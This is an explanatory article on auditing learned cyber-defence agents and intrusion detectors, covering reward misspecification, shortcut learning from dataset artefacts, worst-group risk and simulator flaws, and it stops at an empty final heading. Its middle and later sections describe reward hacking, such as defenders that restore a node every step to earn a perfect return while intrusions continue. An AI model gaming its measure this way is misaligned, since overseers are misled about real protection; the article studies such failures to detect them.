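# Checking that a learned security agent follows the signal its designers intended

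## Why a high score does not show what an agent has learned

A security agent is a learned system that detects, investigates or responds to attacks on computers, or that carries out attacks in tests. Its developers supply data or a simulated network, a numerical measure of success, and a training procedure that adjusts the system until the measure improves. They usually then use the same measure as evidence that the system works. But an agent can reach the same score by learning any of many different rules, some of which work only on the data or network it was trained on. Developers therefore need a separate check to find out which rule the agent follows.

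The simplest security agent is a detector, which labels a program file or a record of network traffic as malicious or harmless. A network defender monitors a whole network and can also isolate machines, remove intruders or rebuild infected computers. Such defenders mostly learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A language-model agent is a large language model with access to tools. It reads alerts and logs, runs a command, and uses the output to choose the next one. Most of its knowledge comes from general text rather than practice on one network, so its developers can rarely say which data produced a given habit.

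### One decision: whether to restore a host

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, and a single decision is enough to introduce it. The example is set in the second CAGE challenge, a public contest held in 2022 that Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) describe in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*. The AI systems entered in the contest are now outdated, but researchers still run experiments on the same network. A defender, the blue agent, protects a factory's small network against a scripted attacker, the red agent. The red agent starts with full control ("root access") of one office machine and works towards an operational server that the factory depends on.

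At each step, the blue agent receives a 52-bit observation describing suspicious activity and suspected compromise on 13 hosts (computers on the network), then picks one of 145 actions. Its policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. Suppose the bits for one server suggest a break-in. The action Remove carries no penalty and throws out an intruder who has only ordinary user access, but it fails against one with root access. Restore rebuilds the server and always works, but it disrupts the server.

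After each step the agent receives a reward, which Kiely and colleagues define as

$$r = -0.1(h-1) - s - b - 10m$$

where *h* is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has root access, *s* is the number of servers in the same state, *b* is 1 if the agent used Restore, and *m* is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. (The formula subtracts 1 from *h* because the blue agent can never clear the attacker's starting machine.) The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode of 30, 50 or 100 steps. The best possible return is zero.

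The observation does not settle whether the intruder on the server has root access. This is partial observability: the agent sees evidence about the network, while the ground truth, what actually happened there, stays hidden. Say the chance of root access is *p*. Restore costs 1 point for certain. Remove costs nothing if the intruder has user access. If the intruder has root access, Remove fails, the server costs 1 point in that step, and the Restore that follows costs another. The expected cost of trying Remove first is 2*p*, so it is the better choice whenever *p* is below one half. (The sum ignores whatever else the attacker does with the extra step.)

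Two strong entries to the contest seem not to have learned this. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, replayed the first- and third-place entries and compared each action with the simulator's record of the true state. Roughly 65–70% of the Restores hit hosts where the attacker had only user access, so Remove would have worked just as well without a penalty. The agents could not see the true state, and some of those Restores may have been reasonable precautions. Still, when only around one third of the hosts have root access, the toy calculation does not favor Restore. Each unnecessary Restore lowered the return, but the return is a sum, so nobody could have identified the pattern from it.

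### The simulators, and the distance to real networks

Agents make far too many mistakes during training to be trained on a network that is in use, so nearly all of this work happens in simulators. In a simulator, each host is a software object whose variables represent its state. An emulator runs actual operating systems on virtual machines, which is slower but more realistic.

CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, is the simulator used in the CAGE challenges. The first two challenges used a small office network and the third a network of drones. The second has three scripted attackers. B-line has the layout in advance and heads straight for the operational server, Meander takes over each part of the network before moving on, and Sleep does nothing. MiniCAGE is a faster, debugged version of this second challenge. The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, has a team of blue agents. *What a CAGE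 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), an audit of that benchmark, reports that its reward penalizes work that simulated users lose, services they cannot reach and the attacker's disruptive actions.

Yawning Titan is much more abstract. It represents the network as a graph, and the agent sees which nodes connect, how vulnerable each one is and whether the attacker controls it. In the version that Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used for *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, the defender can scan the network, restore a node or, in some runs, place a decoy. CyberBattleSim, which Microsoft released in 2021, is similarly abstract. It models an office network in which an attacker who is already inside moves from machine to machine.

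All of these make simplifications that shape what agents learn. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* that in the second CAGE challenge the blue agent by default observes every action of the red agent. They considered it realistic to detect 50% of new user accounts, 15% of new processes and 5% of new sessions. An agent that detected every attack in training has had no reason to learn how to handle undetected ones.

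Learned defenders remain a research subject. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, found no system in operational use, and Oesch and colleagues reported the same a year later. Those findings are old by now, but the position has apparently not moved: Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. (Automatic response as such is common. It runs on hand-written playbooks.)

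Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic recent trial, described in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained defenders in a simulator and then put them on a network of 37 virtual machines, where an automated attacker had two hours to do damage while simulated employees sent email and opened files. The return penalizes defenders for harm the attacker causes and for shutting down or isolating machines. The attacker was either "guided", following a short path to one target, or "exploratory", roaming the network. For comparison, five people with experience of log analysis did the same job, three against the guided attacker and two against the exploratory one.

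| Defender (simulated employees present) | Mean return, guided attacker | Mean return, exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −2,883 | −10,875 |
| Hand-written rule: act on every alert | −9,525 | −12,157 |
| Learned, no false alerts in training | −13,205 | −14,270 |
| Learned, 1% false and missed alerts in training | −5,812 | −8,597 |
| People | −2,956 | −2,875 |

In the guided column, doing nothing scores within 3% of employing people. The people stopped part of the attack but caused downtime, while the empty policy let the whole attack happen and caused no downtime. Nyberg and colleagues explain that their scenario penalizes lost availability heavily and that the guided attacker captures few valuable machines. That explanation is fair, but it also means that this score alone cannot distinguish an absent defender from a competent one. The two defenders' scores differ clearly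 against the exploratory attacker. The learned agents' designers call the approach "far from being practical", mainly because false alerts trigger the agents.

### Three ways to score well for the wrong reason

The simplest fault is a misspecified reward, which measures the wrong thing. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) give an example in *SoK*, their review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for security. A network defender learns to lock every account, which earns a high score if the reward depends only on break-ins. Bates and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which some simulators let an attacker seize a machine and lose it again within one time step. The reward depends only on the state at the end of the step, so the break-in does not affect the score. When an agent exploits such a gap, researchers call it reward hacking.

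Even when the reward or the label is right, an agent can learn a shortcut, which means it relies on an input that predicts success in training but has no causal link to the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two sources of misleading correlations. Some exist in the world. For example, waterbirds appear mostly in front of water, so a classifier can identify the bird from the background. Others come from how the data was gathered, as when every photograph of a waterbird carries the same photographer's signature. A scripted attacker that always connects from the same port would create a correlation of the second kind. The clean simulator of Nyberg and colleagues had a related defect. An alert in the simulator always meant an attack, so acting on every alert was sound, but on the test network, with employees at work, each type of attack alert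 had on average a 3.3% chance of being falsely raised at each time step.

The remaining fault is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns to pursue something that matched the intended goal during training but differs from it later. A defender trained only against B-line, which always targets the operational server, could learn to keep intruders away from whatever matters most, or it could learn to keep that one server clean. Both goals produce the same behaviour in every training episode. If the valuable data then moves to another machine, an agent with the narrower goal will keep guarding the old server skilfully, even though it reads the evidence correctly. An agent that relies on a shortcut, by contrast, misjudges the situation. In practice the distinction is not always clear, because an agent also infers which server matters from its inputs.

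If the reward and ground truth already disagree in training, the developer has to change the reward. If they disagree only after training, changing the reward will probably do nothing, and the developer needs training conditions in which the unwanted rule fails. McFadden and colleagues found that 35% of the papers they reviewed had problems in how they modelled the security task, a category that includes misaligned rewards. Half of the papers did not fully establish that the gains came from the learned policy rather than from capabilities built into the environment.

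### An artefact that beats the real evidence

An invented example shows how developers following ordinary good practice can select a shortcut and then certify it. A detector uses two yes-or-no inputs to decide whether a host is compromised, and half of the hosts are. The first input is a real sign of compromise and is right 95% of the time in both training and deployment. The second is an artefact of the scripted attacker, and is right 98% of the time in training but only 50% in deployment. The two inputs err independently.

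On 10,000 training cases, the real sign makes 500 errors and the artefact 200, so a procedure that minimises errors picks the artefact. Giving a detector both inputs to blend does not protect it. The inputs disagree in 680 cases, and the artefact is right in 490 of these and the real sign in 190. The best possible rule on this data therefore follows the artefact in every disagreement. It always gives the same answer as the artefact, and the real sign affects only how confident it is.

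The developer then tests the detector on 10,000 cases that were not used in training. These cases come from the same scripted attacker, so relying on the artefact again gives the right answer about 98% of the time. The margin of error is only about 0.3 percentage points, but the test still favours the wrong rule, because a detector that used the real sign would score 95%.

In deployment, the artefact is wrong in 5,000 of 10,000 cases, and the real sign is still wrong in 500. The two inputs now disagree half the time. When they disagree, the real sign is right 95% of the time, but the detector follows the artefact.

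The example depends on 98 being larger than 95, which is not unusual. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* reports that models tend to learn a misleading feature when it is less noisy than the relevant ones. Real signs of intrusion are noisy because attackers try to hide them, while a script repeats itself exactly. Real detectors also have hundreds of inputs and may rely only partly on an artefact, which would make the fall in score smaller and harder to notice.

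If the artefact's training accuracy is also 95%, the data no longer favour either rule. This is underspecification, where several different rules fit the training and test data equally well, so the score does not show which one the agent learned. Chance details of the training run may then decide which rule it learns. Something similar happened, harmlessly, in the second CAGE challenge. Against B-line over 100 steps, the top three entries had mean returns between about −11 and −14, while the weakest fell below −50. Yet one of the top three worked by inspecting hosts and removing intruders, while the other two relied on decoys. Kiely and colleagues could see this difference from counts of actions. The entry that inspected and removed also had a mix of actions very similar to that of an entry outside the top three, but they declined to conclude that the two strategies were the same because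 they did not have the observations behind each action.

### What a test can prove

People may look inside an agent to debug it or to audit it. Debugging is an open-ended search for a fault and its cause, such as why the return collapsed in a particular episode. An audit checks the agent against stated requirements in a way that others can verify. For instance, it might check that the agent never restores the operational server without first confirming root access. Audits need records, and the experts whom Lohn and colleagues interviewed wanted defenders to log both their decisions and the reasons for them, so that people could review afterwards what happened too fast to supervise. An agent can pass an honest audit and still have a fault that no requirement covers.

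Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision. It is often an attribution, which scores how much each input contributed, so a developer can see whether a particular Restore was based on evidence from that host or on something unrelated. A global explanation covers the whole policy. One common method is to train a surrogate model, a simple readable model such as a decision tree that imitates the complex one. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's decisions match the original's. The surrogate can fall short for mundane reasons. Nyberg and colleagues tried a tree on one of their agents, but the tree referred to specific machines in one network, while the agent's policy applied to networks of any size.

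In all of this work, passing a finite set of tests cannot prove that a fault is absent, although one example can prove that it exists.

The example has to be of the right sort. A single wrong decision settles little, because a detector that follows the real sign is also wrong one time in twenty. A counterfactual pair does better: two inputs that are alike except for one feature. Take a host, change only the artefact, and run the detector on both versions. If the verdict flips, the verdict depended on the artefact, and no later success can undo that finding. (For a policy that picks actions partly at random, the comparison is between the probabilities of each action.)

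Passed tests support a weaker claim. If 3,000 independent tests all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1% on inputs drawn in the same way. The detector in the example would score 98% on any number of held-out cases from the scripted attacker, but that score may not hold against a real attacker, who chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. Testing every input is rarely feasible. The 52 bits of the second CAGE challenge allow about 4.5 quadrillion combinations. Many would never occur, but testing them all at a million a second would take about 140 years, and that would cover only single observations. Ruling out a specific fault requires analysing the rule itself to show that no path through it uses the artefact, which is feasible for a small enough rule but usually not for a large neural network.

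## How security datasets teach the wrong signal

The artefacts a detector learns usually enter the data when it is recorded. An intrusion dataset needs labelled traffic, but traffic from a working network has no labels, so researchers build a test network and attack it themselves. They often launch the attacks from one machine and use other machines to produce the harmless traffic. They also tend to run one kind of attack at a time, which makes labelling easy because they can label everything the attack machine sent between, for example, two and four o'clock as that attack.

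A program then condenses the packets into flow records. Each record summarises one exchange between two machines, giving their addresses, ports (numbers that identify a service on each machine), start time, duration and amount of data. The records therefore include the attack machine's address and the time of the attack. These match the label almost perfectly because the researchers used them to assign it, so a training procedure that minimises errors will rely on them.

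Finally, the developer shuffles all the records and sets a fifth of them aside for testing. An attack that produced 10,000 flows leaves about 8,000 in the training set and 2,000 in the test set. These flows all have the same address and come from the same afternoon, so a detector that has memorised the address easily passes the test.

### What reviewers found in published work

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from ten years of leading security conferences and identified ten recurring pitfalls, three of which matter here. Sampling bias, where the data does not represent what the detector will meet in use, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, where training uses information that would not be available in practice, such as test-set records or malware from a later year, affected 73%. Spurious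 correlation, where artefacts create shortcuts, affected 20%. That last figure is probably too low, because the reviewers counted a pitfall only if it was evident from the paper, and many papers did not try to explain the model's decisions.

An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows how a detector can learn a shortcut from sampling bias. Google's official store supplies about 80% of the apps in AndroZoo, a large public collection of Android software. Among apps that at least ten virus scanners flag, about 70% come from Chinese markets. A dataset sampled without regard to origin will therefore mostly combine harmless apps from Google's store with malicious apps from Chinese markets. Arp and colleagues trained a detector on such a mixture, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because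 harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones ten to one. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the presence of the address play.google.com.

Another experiment used a recording of the Mirai botnet infecting a small network of cameras and similar devices. The harmless traffic seems to stop as the attack begins, and the number of packets jumps. Arp and colleagues wrote a rule that only counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm when the count is unusual. With one false alarm per thousand packets, the rule caught 99.6% of the attack packets, and Kitsune, a well-known deep-learning detector, caught 88.2%. A detector can therefore do very well on this recording without learning anything specific to Mirai, although the result does not prove that Kitsune relied on packet counts. *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection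 Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2024) later compared Kitsune with three other deep-learning detectors and found that some are more prone than others to rely on packet rates learnt from the training data.

The pitfalls in that catalogue of older detectors persist in newer research. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security. They judged leakage of test data into training to be present or likely in 65.2% of the papers, and spurious correlations in 31%. Most of these verdicts are "likely" rather than established. Because few companies disclose their training data, the reviewers marked leakage as likely if a test set had been online before the model's training cutoff. To measure the effect of leakage, they added 20% of a test set to the training data of models that look for vulnerable code. This raised the F1 score,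 a measure of detection quality from 0 to 1, by roughly 0.08 to 0.11.

Leakage can also happen without a careless split. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (Soltaniani, 2026) studied detectors that search source code for passwords and keys left in by mistake. Programmers copy code, so the standard dataset contains many duplicates, and a random split puts copies of the same sample in both the training and test sets. This distorted the scores of every model tested.

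### An audit of an IoT benchmark

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) analyzes CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices released the same year. The dataset holds 3,617,388 flows, of which 741,907 belong to seven kinds of attack. One kind is ARP spoofing, in which the attacker reroutes other devices' traffic through its own machine. In the other six kinds, 99.5% of the flows came from a single address. The dataset's creators also recorded harmless background traffic first, then each kind of attack in a separate period.

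Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on four selections of columns. The core is 55 columns that describe behaviour, such as packet sizes, volumes and the gaps between packets. They split the data so that no recording contributed flows to both training and test sets, and repeated everything with three random splits. Their main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the attack and harmless classes. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm).

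| Columns given to the model | Boosted trees (LightGBM) | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, ports, protocol metadata, host identifiers (75) | 88.36% | 89.11% | 88.66% | 89.86% |
| The same without host identifiers (69) | 88.07% | 89.09% | 88.65% | 89.33% |
| Behaviour only (55) | 92.58% | 92.59% | 92.55% | 90.62% |
| Behaviour and timestamps (61) | 99.28% | 97.37% | 84.07% | 90.62% |

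Deleting the addresses changed almost nothing, even though one address marked nearly all the attacks. Deleting the ports and protocol metadata as well raised the scores of the tree-based models and the neural network by about four points. Roy and Minu conclude that those columns had tied the models to the test network. They may be right, but the standard deviations in these rows are between 6 and 8 points over only three runs, so the improvement could be noise. (For the behaviour columns, three of the four models have the same standard deviation, 8.18 points. This suggests that the score depends mainly on which recordings land in the test set.)

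The evidence on timestamps is much stronger. LightGBM caught 35.66% of the ARP spoofing flows from behaviour alone and 99.50% with timestamps, with a standard deviation below half a percentage point in both cases. LightGBM uses decision trees, which can split time at several points and flag all traffic between two of them as suspicious. A linear model gives time a single weight, so it can only rate later traffic as steadily more or less suspicious, and adding timestamps did not change its score. The neural network got worse on average, apparently because one of its three runs missed most of the denial-of-service attacks.

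Without the suspect columns, the models could not detect DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine contacts its controller through what look like ordinary lookups of internet names. Three of the four models caught 27.78% of these flows with all 75 columns and none with behaviour alone. Roy and Minu attribute the difference to the attacker's address. That is plausible, but the comparison also removes ports and metadata, so it does not isolate the effect of the address. The 27.78% figure may also be unreliable. Recalls of 25%, 25% and 33.3% in the three runs would produce exactly the reported mean and standard deviation, and if those were the recalls, some test sets may have held only a few beaconing flows.

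### Finding candidates in encrypted traffic

Roy and Minu knew which columns to suspect. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents BiasSeeker, a tool for finding suspect fields in data with hundreds of them. The paper studies classifiers of encrypted traffic, which rely on headers, sizes and timing because they cannot read packet contents. BiasSeeker examines the dataset itself and needs no trained model, unlike Trustee, which explains a trained classifier with a readable tree.

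The tool extracts every packet field and measures how much each one reveals about the label. The basic quantity is mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

It is zero when the field *X* and the label *Y* are independent, and it grows as the field becomes more informative. A field with very many different values will seem informative by chance, so BiasSeeker uses an adjusted version:

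$$\mathrm{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y) - E}{\max\{H(X),H(Y)\} - E}$$

Here *E* is the mutual information expected if the labels were shuffled at random, and *H* is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable before seeing any evidence. A score near 0 means the field predicts the label no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it determines the label.

A high score only makes a field a candidate. In the earlier invented example, the artefact that was right 98% of the time would score about 0.86 and the real sign of compromise, right 95% of the time, about 0.71. Both would be near the top of the list, and nothing in the numbers says which is the artefact. A person has to decide that from knowledge of the protocol. Wang and colleagues sort the candidates into three groups:

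- Identifiers that leak the label, such as addresses, ports and the server name that a client sends when it opens an encrypted connection.
- Counters and clocks with arbitrary starting values, such as TCP sequence numbers. The differences between successive packets carry meaning, but the absolute values mostly identify the session.
- Low-level fields that reflect the state of the network, such as the TCP window size, which is the amount of data a machine is ready to receive.

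One test of window size compared traffic from the same applications on two networks, one fast and stable, the other slow and losing 2.5% to 5% of its packets. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 2.36 for window size and 0.06 for packet length. A classifier that relies on window size is therefore likely to perform worse when the connection changes.

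Ranking fields by their mutual information with the label can miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of fields. Suppose attacks are exactly the flows in which two yes-or-no fields differ. Each field alone may then have zero mutual information with the label, even though the pair determines it completely, so the ranking would miss both. Wang and colleagues' argument that shortcuts should rank high, because any field a model exploits must share some information with the label, fails in such cases.

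To test whether classifiers use the candidates, Wang and colleagues blanked out fields in six of their 19 datasets and measured the accuracy of a pre-trained neural network and a decision tree. Blanking addresses and ports lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. The largest fall was on a task with ten families of ransomware, where the decision tree's accuracy dropped from 38.1% to 27.2%. Wang and colleagues report an equally consistent fall when the server name was blanked, but in their results accuracy rose slightly in four of the 12 combinations. All these tests drew training and test flows from the same dataset, so they can show that addresses help there, but not how much accuracy a classifier would lose on a network with different addresses.

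### Average risk and worst-group risk

To see a shortcut that the overall error rate hides, the developer divides the data into groups, one for each combination of label and artefact. Let $p_g$ be the share of cases in group *g* and $R_g$ the detector's error rate there. Then

$$R_{\text{avg}} = \sum_g p_g R_g, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \max_g R_g, \qquad \text{gap} = R_{\text{worst}} - R_{\text{avg}}$$

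*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition but replaces the error rate with a general measure of loss. The following numbers are invented. The artefact is a connection from the address range that the attack scripts used.

| Group | Flows | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, artefact present | 4,900 | 49 | 1% |
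| Attack, artefact absent | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Benign, artefact present | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Benign, artefact absent | 4,900 | 49 | 1% |
| All | 10,000 | 208 | 2.1% |

The average risk is 2.1%, the worst-group risk is 70%, and the gap is 67.9 percentage points. A second detector that errs on 5% of every group has a higher average risk, 5%, but no gap. If the artefact becomes useless in deployment, so that all four groups are equally common, the first detector's average error rises to 28% while the second's stays at 5%. Worst-group risk is useful because the average can't exceed it, however the proportions of the groups change, as long as the error rate within each group stays the same.

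A classifier's accuracy can be much lower on some groups than on average. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image classifier on the waterbird problem, where the background is the shortcut. It classified 97.3% of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst.

Measuring the gap requires enough cases in the rare groups. With 100 flows, the 70% in the table has a margin of error of about 9 points. Some groups may have no cases at all, which *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls perfect spurious correlation. The IoT dataset has both problems. Outside ARP spoofing, only 3,436 attack flows came from an address other than the usual one. The dataset also has a period of purely harmless traffic, so nobody can calculate an error rate for attacks in that period.

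The developer must also know the artefact to define the groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) partly removes this requirement. Its method applies a fixed disturbance to every training input after training and records which predictions flip. Predictions tend not to change for cases that fit the shortcut, because one shared rule covers them all, but flip far more often for the exceptions, which the model has fitted one by one. Giving those cases more weight in a new round of training raised worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. Whether this method works on network traffic is an open question.

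### What each check can miss

Removing a feature is the easiest check, but the result depends on whether the developer removes it before or after training. Arp and colleagues studied models that identify the author of a program, using entries to a programming contest. Many contestants paste the same personal template into every entry and leave much of it unused. Stripping the unused code from only the test programs cut accuracy by 48%. When the models were also retrained without it, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. The original models relied heavily on the templates, but retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy from other features. A developer who only checks accuracy after retraining could therefore underestimate how much the original model relied on the artefact. If several columns carry the same artefact, removing one may change nothing, with or without retraining.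 That could be why deleting the addresses from the IoT dataset had so little effect.

Splitting training and test data by whole recordings, periods or sites exposes memorised details without anyone having to identify them first. In the IoT audit, LightGBM with all 75 columns caught 80.60% of attacks under this kind of split and 93.49% when Roy and Minu shuffled individual flows. Macro-F1 hardly differed (88.36% against 87.99%) because the shuffled split also produced more false alarms. A developer who looked only at that score would have missed the leak.

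Splitting the dataset by recording did not expose the model's reliance on timestamps. LightGBM reached 99.28% on held-out recordings because they came from the same period as the training recordings of the same attack. Splitting by date would break that link, but each kind of attack in this dataset has its own dates, so the later test set would consist of attacks absent from training. A low score could then mean either that the model could no longer use timestamps or that it failed on unfamiliar attacks.

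Testing on another network is the most demanding check and the hardest to interpret. The attacks, traffic mix and labelling may all differ, so a lower score does not identify the artefact. A good score rules out only artefacts that the second network lacks. If the same team ran the same attack scripts on both networks, any patterns specific to those scripts will be in both datasets. Pooling data from several places does not replace this test. When Arp and colleagues trained and tested a malware detector separately on three app markets, its F1 scores were 0.879, 0.838 and 0.807. On a random sample from the whole collection it scored 0.885, higher than on any single market, which they read as a sign of sampling bias. Collecting data repeatedly on different networks, which the netUnicorn platform is built to support, helps most when every network supplies both attacks and harmless traffic.

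### When context is real evidence

Addresses, ports and times can be valid evidence for a detector. If a factory controller is supposed to talk to exactly two machines, a connection from a third is a good reason for an alarm. Arp and colleagues accept that the same correlation can be spurious in one setting and valid in another, and they recommend stating the objective before training. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about server names, which are sensible evidence for identifying an application but unreliable for detecting malware, because malware writers can change them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives the example of classifying birds by habitat, where the background is the relevant feature and the bird is a distraction.

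This objection is correct that the answer depends on the task, but a developer still needs a way to judge a particular column. A workable criterion is why the feature goes with the label. The feature is evidence if the reason is a fact about the protected site that will still hold when the detector is in use, and an artefact if the reason is a choice somebody made while collecting the data. The developer can check this by imagining the same attack run from another machine or on another day. In the IoT dataset, the address and date would change and the traffic would still be an attack, so both are artefacts. In the factory, an attack from any unauthorised machine would still break the rule about who may talk to the controller. The useful feature there is "not on the permitted list", which would be safer to give the detector than the raw address.

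Even legitimate context can fail, because an attacker may take over one of the two permitted machines. The developer should therefore measure the error rate for attacks from permitted addresses separately, and keep the feature only if that rate is acceptable. If the data contains no such attacks, someone will have to stage them. The permission list also changes when the factory replaces equipment, so a detector that relies on it needs rechecking each time. If a developer can't explain why a column predicts attacks, which may well be true of some of the 12 metadata columns in the IoT dataset, they should probably leave it out until someone can.

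## When the reward or the simulator measures the wrong thing

A network defender trained in a simulator learns from a reward, not from a labelled dataset whose artefacts it could pick up. The simulator calculates this reward from its own account of the network. If that account is wrong, the agent learns from the error, and developers who judge the agent by its return will not notice. Two groups looked for such errors in widely used simulators. Bates and colleagues compared the reward with the break-ins that happened, and Rice and colleagues compared the actions that agents chose with those that the simulator carried out.

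### Break-ins that start and end within one step

In Yawning Titan and the second CAGE challenge, the attacking red agent normally moves before the defending blue agent, so blue can undo a break-in before the simulator calculates the reward. In an example from Bates and colleagues, the attacker holds three nodes partway through a step, but the defender clears one before the step ends, so the reward counts only two. On a real network, the attacker would have had time to copy files or steal passwords on the third machine.

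Their remedy is a ground-truth score, which takes the higher of the two counts:

$$\mathrm{Score}_{GT}(t) = \max\left(m_t^{\text{intra}},\, m_t^{\text{end}}\right)$$

Here $m_t^{\text{intra}}$ is the number of compromised nodes during step *t*, and $m_t^{\text{end}}$ is the number at its end. The example gives max(3, 2) = 3. Lower scores are better, and the results below are per-step averages.

A reward that checks for compromised nodes only at the end of each step can miss intrusions on nearly every step. In one Yawning Titan setting, the attacker moves first and attacks on 90% of steps, always successfully. Some of the agents received one point for each step that ended with no compromised nodes. By restoring a node on every step, they earned the maximum return of 100 over 100 steps, even though an average of 0.9 nodes were compromised per step. No defender can lower that average when the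 attacker moves first, but a reader would normally take a return of 100 to mean that the attacker never got in.

The turn order also changed what the agents learned. When the defender moved first and could place decoys, agents with the same reward restored almost nothing and placed a decoy on 99 of 100 steps. When the order was random, so that the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, scores got much worse for every reward Bates and colleagues tried. Real attackers do not take turns, so a policy that depends on the order has learned a feature of the simulator.

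The ground-truth score also has limits. It requires the simulator's internal state, so nobody can calculate it on a live network. It counts an office laptop and a critical server equally and does not measure the disruption the defender causes.

### Simple rewards and engineered rewards

Researchers can use the ground-truth score to compare agents trained on different rewards, because the score does not depend on the training reward. Bates and colleagues used it to compare dense rewards, which give feedback on most steps, with sparse rewards, which are zero except in a few states. Their most complex dense reward for Yawning Titan subtracts 1 for each compromised node, 0.5 for a restore, 0.25 for a decoy and 0.1 for doing nothing. The sparse reward that did best there is +1 when no node is compromised, −1 when all are, and zero otherwise.

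The experiment used 25 trained agents for each setting and tested each one over 1,000 episodes. Averaged over networks of 2 to 50 nodes and three turn orders, the sparse reward led to 2.00 compromised nodes per step and the complex dense reward to 6.21. Most of this difference came from the larger networks. With 50 nodes the scores were 6.58 and 16.06, while with two nodes the complex reward was slightly better (0.85 against 0.92). The published breakdown also gives an impossible 8.73 compromised nodes for the complex reward in a five-node network. The average of 6.21 implies about 1.65 for that network, so the error probably did not affect the main result.

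Sparse rewards usually make learning harder because an untrained agent rarely reaches a rewarded state. This problem doesn't arise in network defence, because every episode starts with a clean network and the agent collects points from the beginning. A sparse reward that penalised only the loss of every node did worst, at 10.29. Once an agent has learned to avoid total defeat, that reward is nearly always zero and the agent has nothing more to learn from it.

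The results in MiniCAGE are less clear. A different sparse reward did best there. It gives a point for each step that ends with no compromised nodes and the attacker still among the office machines. The table compares it with the standard CAGE reward from the first section.

| MiniCAGE, 100-step episodes | Sparse reward | Standard CAGE reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised hosts per step | 1.29 | 1.41 |
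| The same, in the worst 5% of test runs | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server per episode | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access to the operational server, per episode | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Privileged access to enterprise hosts, per episode | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access to office machines, per episode | 20.64 | 4.20 |
| Restores of enterprise hosts per episode | 3.01 | 57.36 |
| Restores of office machines per episode | 62.93 | 16.31 |

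The 95% intervals for the first row overlap slightly (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51). The difference is small but probably real, since it is about twice its standard error. The standard reward did better in the next two rows. Agents trained on the sparse reward let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often, and their worst runs were worse. A factory that depends on that server might reasonably prefer agents trained on the standard reward. Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards partly because they lower risk, which is true of their Yawning Titan results but not of the worst runs in MiniCAGE.

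In the remaining rows, agents trained on the sparse reward kept the attacker among the office machines, while agents trained on the standard reward let it through and then repeatedly rebuilt the enterprise hosts. The standard reward encourages this second strategy. An agent loses 0.1 points for each step an office machine is compromised and 1 point for each Restore, so restoring an office machine improves its score only if the attacker would otherwise hold the machine for more than ten steps. A compromised enterprise host loses the agent 1 point per step, so a Restore makes up for its own penalty almost at once. This calculation ignores that the attacker has to go through the office machines to reach the others. An agent could learn that from later penalties, but Bates and colleagues suspect that the immediate penalties lead it to let the attacker through instead.

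The comparison also depends on the choice of average. Measured with the standard CAGE reward, the agents trained on the sparse reward had a worse mean per step (−1.37 against −0.99) but a better median (−0.97 against −1.09). Bates and colleagues attribute the lower mean to disruptions of the operational server, each of which subtracts 10 points. But by their counts, the extra disruptions account for only about 2.5 points of the 38-point gap between the means per episode, so something else must explain most of it.

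They also found that sparse rewards led to fewer Restores in MiniCAGE (66 per episode, against 86 with complex rewards), although nothing in the sparse rewards penalises a Restore. In the Yawning Titan setting where the attacker moves first, the sparse-reward agents restored more often, on all 100 steps against 81 for the complex-reward agents. A real company could not work on machines that are constantly being rebuilt. A developer who adopts a sparse reward should therefore count disruptive actions separately and decide beforehand how many are acceptable.

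### Paying for actions that never ran

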